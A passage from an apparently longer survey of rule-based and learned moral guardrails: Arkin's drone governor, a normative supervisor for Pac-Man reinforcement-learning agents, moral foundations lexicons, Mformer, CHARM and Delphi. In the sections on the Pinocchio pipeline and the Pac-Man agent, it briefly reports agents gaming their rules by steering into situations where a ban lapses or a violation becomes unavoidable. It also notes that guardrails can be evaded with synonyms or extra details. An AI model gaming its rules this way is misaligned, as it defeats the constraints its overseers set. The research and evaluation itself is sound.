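Arkin and colleagues demonstrated a prototype in two scenarios with a simulated drone. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In the first scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and the governor blocks the attack.

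In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and a mission rule requires the drone to engage convoys. The governor rejects a release position that would damage the hospital and selects one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A prohibition protects the hospital absolutely, while the taxi's passengers count only as expected casualties, and the limit for this target allows a few deaths.

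These scenarios show that the program follows its own rules, but not how often its decisions would be right, since the simulator supplied the facts, and the weapon data and damage limits were hypothetical. On a real drone, the perception system would have to classify each person or vehicle and give each classification a degree of certainty, which the governor would compare with a threshold set before the mission. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification "a major assumption" of the research.

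### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the next engine in 2021 in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with rewards for doing well. Their agent plays Pac-Man, moving through a maze and eating food pellets while two ghosts wander about. If Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The researchers added a rule, taken from earlier work, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

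The agent can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, so it has no action called "eat". The supervisor connects the rule to these moves with constitutive norms, which have the form "in this context, x counts as y".

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two squares to the north, at (2, 5). If they move towards each other, they will meet at (2, 4). The supervisor handles the position like this:

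1. It translates the state of the game into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared.
2. A constitutive norm says that a ghost at (2, 5) counts as within northern range of Pac-Man at (2, 3).
3. Another says that if a scared ghost is within northern range and Pac-Man must not eat it, then Pac-Man must not move north.
4. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives the ban on moving north.
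5. The supervisor removes "north" from the list of moves, and the agent picks the best of the others.

When every move breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each move by assuming it is obligatory, counting the rules that apply, and subtracting those that the assumption defeats. It recommends the move with the highest score as the lesser evil.

In the 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games with each set of rules. The table gives their results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts for points.

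| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and stay off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts cut the number eaten by a factor of 40, and the agent won just as often. Its score inevitably fell, because ghosts are worth up to 800 points a game. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, with rarely more than 50 rules.

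About 43 ghosts still died in those 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the agent has no legal move in only two kinds of position, both of which involve ghosts trapping it in a corridor or a dead end. (In the 2021 tests, the same rule had given perfect compliance, but over only 100 games.)

The supervisor can also approve a move that leads to a violation. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, Pac-Man eats the pellet, the ghost becomes scared, and Pac-Man eats the ghost. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked, so moving there broke no rule. The researchers found this case in the supervisor's log of violations and wrote a new rule to keep the agent away from such places, without having to retrain it.

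The last two rows of the table have stricter rules and much worse results. Some food pellets lie in the areas around the power pellets, so an agent that obeys the last rule can't win. Under the rule in the row above, the agent can win, but its training did not account for the supervisor. It keeps ranking the move onto the power pellet highest, the supervisor keeps removing that move, and the second-best choice is sometimes to stop. The agent can then stay in place until a ghost eats it.

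### Putting the rules into training as well

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tried to fix this by using the supervisor during training. Each time the agent chooses an action, the prover checks whether the rules forbid it, and if so the agent receives a penalty. The agent keeps its expected penalties separate from its expected score. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which behaviour counts as compliant.

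The rules for this experiment form a small value ontology. The top rule is only that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The rules define only this one way of violating benevolence, but an author could add others without changing the top rule.

Neufeld tested every combination of training and filtering on a tiny board, three squares by five, with one ghost.

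| Penalties in training | Supervisor filters moves | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training alone reduced violations by five sixths, which still left 142 in 1,000 games. Filtering alone eliminated them but made the agent play badly. With both, the agent got its best results and ate one ghost in 1,000 games, in the power-pellet accident. Neufeld compares the filtered agent to a car that finds out a road is private only at the gate and has to turn back. An agent that learned about the ban in training would have taken another route from the start. This is a toy setting, but the result supports the idea that a runtime check works better on a system whose training already reflects the same values.

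The live supervisor can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is broken, but this training method handles them badly. When Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, the supervisor recommended stopping in a position where every move broke the main ban. The training penalty depends only on whether an action breaks the rules, so an agent that has failed in its first duty gets the same penalty whether or not it does the next best thing. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses this with a method that minimises penalties for violations and also covers exceptions and duties with a time element.

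The choice of logic seems to matter less than the choice of rules. Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with a general-purpose solver that gives each broken duty a penalty and a priority level, then looks for the option with the lowest penalty at the highest level. In the version of the game that forbids eating ghosts, their agent won 91.2% of games and ate 0.031 ghosts per game, against 90.7% and 0.043 for the original. It was also faster, averaging 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1.

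### The Pinocchio pipeline

In all these experiments, one author writes the rules and their exceptions. Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a system that includes several stakeholders. Each has an "avatar" that models the arguments the stakeholder would make about a rule. The system combines these arguments into a graph of which arguments attack which, then works out whether the rule survives.

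One of Alcaraz's examples is a ban on stopping in the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception because they have to let passengers in and out, but it accepts that the exception lapses when the taxi is off duty. The law enforcement avatar argues that the exception also lapses if there is a parking space nearby or if the road is high-speed.

Suppose a taxi on duty stops on an ordinary road next to a free parking space. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so it stands and defeats the taxi exception. The exception can then no longer defeat the ban, so the ban applies and the taxi has violated it. Without the parking space, the exception would stand and the taxi would not have violated the ban. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else settles the conflict, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails.

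The system evaluates each state after the agent has reached it and turns violations into a training signal, as Neufeld did. It therefore mainly trains agents rather than blocking their actions, although an operator can switch some norms on or off after training. Alcaraz tested it on a simulated taxi. The thesis also presents an algorithm that learns exceptions from data on past behaviour, because writing them all by hand limits how far the approach can scale.

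When a rule has exceptions, an agent might learn to bring about the conditions that switch it off. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. For instance, a taxi could go on duty just before stopping, without intending to pick anyone up. Neufeld and colleagues had seen something similar in Pac-Man. They allowed the agent to eat any ghost once it had broken the ban, and in 1,000 games it broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. They thought the extra points had taught it to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

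### From typed variables to text

Pac-Man's position is a pair of whole numbers, and each ghost is either scared or not. The supervisor reads these values straight from the game, so they are always correct. The governor's input is less reliable, but it still has a fixed format, with a class such as "combatant" and a number for the certainty. In both systems, the designers could list every variable in advance and write rules about them.

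A paragraph of text has no such variables, so the designers must first choose which of its properties the grounding step should detect.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, chose a single property, which is how uncertain an answer is. Their system gives each answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a tag of low, medium or high uncertainty. It passes the tag to a small engine in Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. In paraphrase, the rules are:

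- If uncertainty is high, warn the user and refer them to an expert.
- If it is medium, give a partial answer and point to a source.
- If it is low, give the full answer with a disclaimer.

Each rule comes with a sentence of explanation for the user. (The paper also prints a second version of the rules, in which the actions have different names and a low tag leads to a confident answer.)

Atf and Lewis link the rules to six virtues, for example the warning to justice and the partial answer to honesty and prudence. But no virtue appears in the printed code, which only looks up an action and an explanation for each tag. The ontology has three terms, with no conflicts between duties, no exceptions and no ranking, so the engine uses almost nothing that deontic logic offers.

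One of the legal answers in their test included the words "not possible to determine liability". The tagger mistakenly marked it as high, and the engine correctly followed the instruction for that tag, which was to warn the user and refer them to an expert. The researchers had set the correct tag beforehand as medium, which should have given the user a partial answer with a source.

The tagger was tested on 20 made-up prompts, half medical and half legal, and got 10 right. The correct label for eight of them was "medium", so a program that always answered "medium" would have scored 40%, compared with the tagger's 50%. The design calls for comparing five answers to each prompt and using the model's token probabilities, but the test used one answer per prompt and a keyword search. Atf and Lewis estimate that an entropy measure would raise accuracy to 64%. That can't be a score on the same test,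 since 64% of 20 is 12.8.

Atf and Lewis also report a coverage of 1.00, meaning that every prompt received some action. This was almost guaranteed, because there is one rule for each possible tag. The share of correct verdicts was 0.50.

The engine gave a warning and a referral for 25% of the prompts about men and none of those about women. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed age and sex from the prompts, although the paper's discussion says it only fell to 11%. With so few prompts, either figure could easily be due to chance.

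One of the paper's two research questions is whether the explanations improve users' trust, but the study had no users. It also didn't compare the tagger with a learned classifier or check whether the answers were true. The missing truth check matters because the tagger looks for words like "might" and "possibly", so a false answer in confident language would get a low tag and reach the user in full.

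The clinic's chatbot would have the same problem. "Your mother has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at ten" contains no hedging or negation, so the tagger would presumably mark it low, and the engine would send it to the daughter with a disclaimer. A Prolog rule against disclosure would take a minute to add, but a list of hedging words can't supply the facts the rule needs.

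## Moral foundations dictionaries: counting moral words

Atf and Lewis's tagger searched answers for words like "might" and "possibly". A moral foundations dictionary works in much the same way, but with moral words such as "cruel" and "unjust". Researchers built these dictionaries to measure moral language in large collections of text, so using them as guardrails would be new. They have some appeal for this because they are fast, need no training and show exactly which words produced a score.

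### Five foundations, three lists

The categories come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory explains differences in moral judgement through five foundations, each with virtues and vices.

| Foundation | Virtues | Vices |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness, protecting others | Cruelty, harm |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, reward according to merit | Cheating, discrimination |
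| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | Betrayal |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and tradition | Disobedience, disorder |
| Sanctity | Purity of the body and of sacred things | Contamination, degradation |

*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), by Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek, reported that liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three moral foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more equally. This research produced the first dictionary. Privacy isn't one of the foundations, so a guardrail built on the theory would have to treat a leaked medical record as harm, or perhaps as betrayal.

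Graham and Haidt compiled the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) by hand. Its 325 entries are the beginnings of words, so "venerat" covers both "venerated" and "veneration". Written out in full, the entries come to 591 words.

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released MFD 2.0, which has 2,104 words, in 2019. They started with typical words for each foundation and found more using a word embedding, which places words with similar uses close together. They then chose by hand which ones to keep. According to *data_dictionary_MFD*, the documentation for a text-analysis package, they recommend MFD 2.0 over the original.

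The extended dictionary, eMFD (2021), draws on 854 crowd annotators instead of experts. Each annotator was assigned news articles and a foundation, and highlighted the passages that expressed it. Each of the 3,270 words has five weights between 0 and 1, one per foundation. The care weight of "suffer" is 0.32, because annotators looking for care highlighted that word 32% of the times they saw it.

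Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, set out the scoring rules. For MFD and MFD 2.0, the score for a foundation f is the share of the text's words that the list assigns to f:

score(f) = (number of words listed under f) / (number of words in the text)

For eMFD, it is the average weight of the words that match:

score(f) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) / m

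Here m is the number of words in the text that appear in eMFD, and each w is the weight of one of those words for f. Words that aren't in eMFD don't affect the score. A 500-word reply with "suffer" as its only match would score 0.32 on care, the same as a reply consisting of that one word.

### A refusal and a false invoice

Suppose an employee asks the clinic's chatbot to bill an insurer for four visits that never happened. The chatbot might refuse: "No. That would defraud the insurer and mislead everyone who reads the bill. It is unjust, and it is illegal." Or it might comply: "Here is the invoice. It lists four visits in March, each forty minutes long, at the usual rate."

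MFD 2.0 lists "defraud" and "mislead" under fairness and "illegal" under authority, as the sample words in Nguyen and colleagues' appendix show. "Unjust" is also a fairness word, according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which used the same dictionary in research on language models. None of the sample words for any of the three lists appears in the invoice. If no other word in either reply is in MFD 2.0, which seems likely for words such as "invoice" and "usual", the scores are:

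| Reply | Words | Fairness | Authority | Other foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0 |
| False invoice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A guardrail that blocked replies with a fairness score above 0.10 would block the refusal and let the invoice through. Reversing the rule to block replies without moral language would also stop the chatbot from giving out opening hours.

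The virtue and vice labels don't show whether a speaker is condemning a fraud or planning one, because "defraud" is a vice word in both cases. ValueNet similarly attached the label Oppression to a sentence about protesting against dictatorship. eMFD might find a match in the invoice, because its list includes many everyday words, but a match on "visits" or "rate" wouldn't be evidence of fraud.

A better list wouldn't solve this, because a guardrail has to decide whether sending a text would be wrong, and a lexicon only detects what the text is about. The invoice is fraudulent because the visits never happened. A program that compared the invoice with the clinic's appointment records would catch the fraud without a list of moral words.

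Even a perfect detector of moral foundations would flag the refusal. Annotators of the training data for learned detectors had instructions to mark a foundation whether a text upheld it or described a violation of it. Nguyen and colleagues merged the virtue and vice labels, partly because cultures differ on what counts as a virtue or a vice and partly because the distinction made the labels noisier.

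### Flaws in the lists

The dictionaries also have problems in their intended use. They are supposed to measure the same five moral foundations, yet Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words in both MFD and MFD 2.0, which is just under half of MFD and less than 14% of MFD 2.0. Of the words in eMFD, 89.5% are in neither of the older lists.

Some of the oddities in eMFD come from its annotation method. When an annotator highlights a passage, every word in it gets some credit, including words unrelated to morality. The highest-weighted care words include "tortured" and "cruel", but also "pocket" and "drivers". "Swamp" is near the top for sanctity, probably because of the slogan "drain the swamp", since the articles date from around the 2016 US presidential election. A list with such a word in it will need regular upkeep.

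MFD 2.0 also lacks some inflections. It contains "desecrate", "desecrates", "desecrated" and "desecrating", but it has "deify" without "deified". A program can reduce each word to its base form before looking it up, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but the word's meaning may still be unclear. "Bully" can be a noun or a verb, and as an adjective it means "excellent". Someone trying to get around a guardrail could simply use a synonym that isn't on the list.

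To test the lists on longer texts, the team scored 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts. The number of matches correlated with post length at 0.59 for MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for eMFD, so counting eMFD matches is almost the same as counting words. Dividing by length removes the correlation, but it also means that a guardrail would score the same moral language lower in a longer reply. If the refusal's 20 words were part of a 400-word reply with no other moral language, the fairness score would drop from 0.15 to 0.0075.

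A single stray match can also decide the result. In one post of about 140 words, the writer has given up on a sister who is addicted to drugs and "refuses to let anyone help her". MFD 2.0 found only one moral word, "refuses", and so labelled the post as about authority.

The experts' own assumptions also got into the lists. MFD 2.0 has "mother" under care and "father" under authority. Posts that mentioned a mother scored higher on care than posts that mentioned a father, and lower on authority. In the clinic's case, the sentence "Your mother has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at ten" reveals a patient's probable cancer to her daughter. Because "mother" is one of its ten words, it would get a care score of 0.10 and, as far as the sample words show, no other score.

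Such errors can change what researchers conclude. When Nguyen and colleagues used MFD 2.0 on Reddit posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness seemed prominent, but only loyalty did when they used their own classifier. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports that neither the virtue words nor the vice words for fairness in MFD 2.0 correlated significantly with the fairness foundation.

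### The lists against learned classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, Mformer, consists of five copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, each trained to detect one foundation. The team used 87,135 texts (tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments) that people had already labelled. They kept back a tenth for testing and compared Mformer with the lexicons and with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. The table gives the AUC of each; random guessing scores 0.5.

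| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | Logistic regression (best version) | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Both classifiers beat all three lists on every foundation. The best result for any lexicon, 0.69, was below the worst for logistic regression, 0.76. eMFD lost even though part of the test favored it: the news sentences came from the same articles used to calculate its weights.

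Mformer's test items came from the same three sources as its training data, though, which usually flatters a classifier. The team therefore tried it on four other collections without retraining:

- On 115 short descriptions of wrongdoing by psychologists, its AUC ranged from 0.75 for loyalty to 0.95 for authority. The figure for MFD 2.0 on authority was 0.69.
- On 320 arguments from debate websites, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86.
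- On about 29,000 rules of thumb for everyday life, it scored between 0.70 and 0.80. The lexicons were often barely better than chance.
- On about 11,000 rules of thumb that people wrote in response to chatbot conversations, it scored between 0.65 and 0.75.

The descriptions of wrongdoing are the closest examples here to the false invoice. In one, a politician pays for work on his own house with federal tax money, and the text never describes this as unfair. A classifier can learn to associate such situations with fairness, while a lexicon can detect them only if the text contains a listed word. Unlike the invoice, though, every description in the collection states what the person did wrong.

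Nguyen and colleagues suspect that faulty labels lowered Mformer's scores on the rules of thumb. For instance, Mformer gave "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" a high fairness score, which counted as an error because the annotators had not marked fairness.

AUC also doesn't show how many flags are wrong or how many texts are missed at a given threshold. With the threshold set to flag the highest-scoring 20% of test items, 79% of Mformer's fairness flags were correct, but it found only 48% of the texts that expressed fairness.

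This comparison was between word lists and a fairly small model. By 2025, researchers could ask a general-purpose language model instead of training one. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the model does better when asked about all five foundations in a single request. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 by between 0.03 and 0.25 compared with asking about each foundation separately. To find out why, they asked about one foundation at a time but gave the model its earlier answers on the other four. That worked about as well as the single request, which suggests that an answer about one foundation is useful evidence about the others.

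They also tested whether adding words from the dictionaries to the prompt would help. Three ways of selecting and weighting the words brought no significant improvement, and neither did adding definitions or worked examples. Most likely the model already associates "swindle" with fairness, and a word list doesn't show how a particular sentence uses the word. Mformer still did better than prompting on the kinds of text it was trained on (tweets, news and Reddit comments), but prompting generally did better on other kinds.

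### When annotators disagree

All of these scores depend on labels from people who often disagree. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means that two annotators agree half the time. On the news articles behind eMFD, agreement ranged from 0.33 for care to 0.44 for sanctity, which means that two annotators gave the same answer about 67% to 72% of the time. Agreement was higher on tweets, at 0.52 to 0.71.

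To score a model, someone must first turn these conflicting marks into a single correct answer. The same two researchers did this differently in two 2025 studies and came to opposite conclusions.

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it. Nguyen and colleagues had used the same rule, reasoning that annotators are more likely to overlook a moral concern than to imagine one. By this measure, language models missed a lot of moral content. They did worst on loyalty and sanctity, and a smaller model trained for the task did better.

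*Beyond Human Judgment* instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. The method estimates how often each person marks a foundation when it is present and how often when it is absent, and uses those rates to calculate the probability that the foundation is present in each text. Because the true labels are unknown, it estimates the labels and the rates together.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose 20% of tweets express loyalty, and each of three annotators catches half of those and wrongly marks 8% of the rest. These error rates are close to the averages in the study. If one annotator marks a tweet and the other two don't, the two possibilities compare like this:

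- Loyalty is present: 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025
- Loyalty is absent: 0.80 × 0.08 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.054

The probability that the tweet expresses loyalty is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.054), or about 32%. If two annotators mark it, the probability rises to 84%. The any-annotator rule would count the tweet as positive in both cases. The probability also depends on who marked the tweet, and would be 79% if the only mark came from an annotator who wrongly marks just 1% of tweets.

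Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on the same collection of tweets. The table shows the share of positive tweets the model missed.

| Foundation | Positive if any annotator marked it | Weighted by annotator reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 58% | 15% |
| Care | 25% | 7% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% |

False positive rates were higher with the weighted labels, rising from 8% to 19% for loyalty, for example. When a model ignores one annotator's doubtful mark, that counts as a miss under the any-annotator rule but may count as a correct negative under the weighted method. The two studies may also have worded their prompts differently, so the labels might not account for the whole gap.

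On average across three collections of text, the models in the later study missed 19.4% of moral content, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models had a higher false positive rate, at 16.1% against 10.1%. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people under-detect moral content and models are better at finding it.

That conclusion may overrate the models. The researchers included each language model as an extra annotator when they estimated the correct labels, so its answers helped determine what counted as correct. An independent expert also reviewed some disagreements and sided with the model in most of them. But the researchers had picked posts where the model marked much more moral content than the annotators did, so the review couldn't show what the model had missed.

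The any-annotator rule suits a guardrail that should send a reply to a human reviewer after a single reasonable objection, and by that rule the models in these studies missed too much. Designers of a guardrail that blocks replies automatically may prefer labels that discount an unreliable mark from a single annotator.

### What the dictionaries do now

The newest comparison, *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), leaves out the three lexicons. It introduces CHARM, an eight-billion-parameter language model with extra training on moral content, and compares it with Mformer, MoVa and others. These are some of the AUC figures, averaged across the foundations.

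| Test set | Mformer | MoVa | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb from chatbot conversations | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Descriptions of wrongdoing | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The MoVa figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current frontier model with the same prompt might do better. CHARM's F1 on the unfamiliar texts in this table was only 0.46 to 0.67, which means a lot of errors for a system that has to give yes-or-no verdicts. Fu and Rizoiu advise against using CHARM on its own for high-stakes moderation.

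CHARM uses a dictionary based on a theory that rivals moral foundations and treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues, introduces this dictionary. It has seven categories, including family, reciprocity and property, and its weights come from crowd annotation, as eMFD's do. CHARM receives a text's scores on these categories along with the text itself.

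When Fu and Rizoiu removed the dictionary scores and the network layers that process them, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on descriptions of wrongdoing. This may be evidence that hand-designed categories can still help a learned classifier, even though adding word lists to a prompt had no effect in MoVa. But the drop could also come from losing the layers. A fairer test would keep the layers and feed them shuffled scores, to see whether the dictionary's content makes the difference.

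eMFD remains in use for testing language models. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, wanted to know whether models still notice what matters morally when a story contains distractions. They gave eMFD to Claude Opus 4.6, which used it to propose 52 themes, such as different kinds of betrayal or care. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 short stories from combinations of those themes.

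The team scored the stories with eMFD and rejected 318 whose moral vocabulary was too thin or didn't match the intended foundation. From the rest, they chose 1,000, favoring those with the highest scores. These covered the virtues and vices of all five foundations, both singly and in pairs from different foundations. The team then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. They used eMFD again to confirm that the irrelevant details had lowered the share of moral words, and two experts checked a sample of the additions.

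Eight language models listed the morally relevant features of each story with and without the distractions. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. This is encouraging, but choosing stories by eMFD score favours those that use familiar moral words. A story that described the clinic's false invoice in plain terms would probably have failed the filter, so the benchmark can't show whether the models would detect that kind of wrongdoing.

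## Delphi: a moral judge trained on examples

Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral judgement, such as "it's good" for helping a friend and "it's bad" for helping a friend spread fake news. Mformer and CHARM, by contrast, can detect that a text is about fairness but don't judge whether an act is fair. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples of people's judgements and gave it no written principles (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

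The team trained Delphi on examples for two reasons. AI systems are bad at applying general rules when the rules conflict, as they do when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The team also thought scientists shouldn't decide which moral principles a machine follows. Their method goes back to a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgements on particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

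### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million items from five existing datasets.

| Source | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb for everyday life, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5am | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
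| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Scenarios of one or two sentences, chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

The 1.7 million items probably contain around 300,000 separate judgements. Most Social Chemistry actions appear in four versions, as a statement and as a question, each with and without some background. Another 478,000 items reuse the same rules of thumb in their original form ("it is kind to protect the feelings of others") and reversed ("it is rude to…").

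Many of the situations come from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and from the advice column Dear Abby. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judgements come from crowdworkers, mainly educated white Americans. ETHICS also has sections on justice, duty, virtue and utilitarianism, but Delphi's training used only short scenarios from its commonsense morality section, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022).

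### Question formats and training

Delphi accepts two main kinds of input:

- In *free-form* mode, the user describes a situation or asks about it. Delphi classifies the action as good, bad or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude".
- In *yes/no* mode, the user enters a moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists". Delphi agrees or disagrees and adds a phrase, here "no, women can".

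A third mode compares two actions, but the team later said that this was not Delphi's intended use.

Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. An earlier project had trained the model further on common-sense questions, and the Delphi team then trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days.

Context in the training examples mattered more than the number of examples. The team trained a smaller model on the 7% of situations that had no added context, such as "ignoring", and it reached 87.1% accuracy. The same model reached 89.7% when trained on only 1% of the data, including situations like "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours".

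This probably helps explain how well Delphi adjusts to details. Its answer is "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. Delphi was right on 88.7% of the 259 situations that the team wrote to test this ability. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, scored 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty.

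### Accuracy against the models of the day

Delphi's best-known result is 92.8% correct judgements on new items from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Delphi's is an average of human ratings of its phrases, while GPT-3's comes from matching its labels automatically. The table uses automatic matching for both, with "good" and "discretionary" merged into one class.

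| Model | Free-form | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3 with no examples | 52.3% | 68.1% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 66.1% | 50.0% |

Delphi's lead is even larger here. But it was trained on 1.4 million items from the same sources as the test, and the test measures how well a model predicts these particular annotators' judgements. A model whose answers about etiquette differed from theirs would score lower without necessarily having worse moral judgement.

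These scores are out of date, because the newest models in the 2025 paper are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. They scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Developers no longer need a special model like Delphi to get a moral judgement from text, because they can ask a general-purpose language model. For guardrails, they mostly use classifiers trained to detect harmful content, or models given a written policy.

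Delphi served as a kind of runtime check in one experiment. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, wrote stories one sentence at a time, proposing five candidates for each. Delphi scored the story so far with each candidate added, and the program kept the one with the best balance of "good" over "bad". Human raters found that the characters in these stories showed more care for others than those in stories where a sentiment classifier chose the sentences (51.3 against 39.3), and the writing was about as good. However, the check could not reject all five candidates.

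### Mistakes in public

The Allen Institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Some of its answers depended on irrelevant details. Practising drums was "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and performing genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, an article from the ethics non-profit Carnegie Council, reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but disapproved of spending $15 billion. Within days of the launch, the website had a new disclaimer because visitors could easily get racist and sexist answers.

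A guardrail with these flaws would be hard to trust even if its average accuracy were high. Someone seeking approval for a harmful act could keep adding cheerful details until the verdict changed.

### Objections and replies

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that Delphi has more fundamental problems than inaccuracy. Delphi can work only if its training situations are representative of those that call for moral judgement, and they doubt anyone could say what a representative sample would be. The Norm Bank's makers took whatever existing datasets contained, much of it from Reddit.

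Jiang and colleagues reply in general terms that learning from examples works if the set is large and carefully curated. But size doesn't correct for a skewed selection, and a million family disputes may include very few about medical records. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection in their 2025 paper, where they describe trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good" as under-represented in the Norm Bank. Delphi made its most embarrassing mistakes on questions of this kind.

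Talat and colleagues also object that the data mixes moral verdicts with other kinds of advice. Delphi answers "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" with "it's bad", which is medical advice. It answers "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" with "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule.

The 2025 paper doesn't name this objection, but it defends including all of these examples by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a reasonable defence of the coffee example, but it doesn't cover the soy milk, where the only issue is the drinker's health. With only the label "bad", a guardrail can't distinguish a reply that describes an unhealthy choice, which may need a warning, from one that helps someone hurt another person, which may need blocking.

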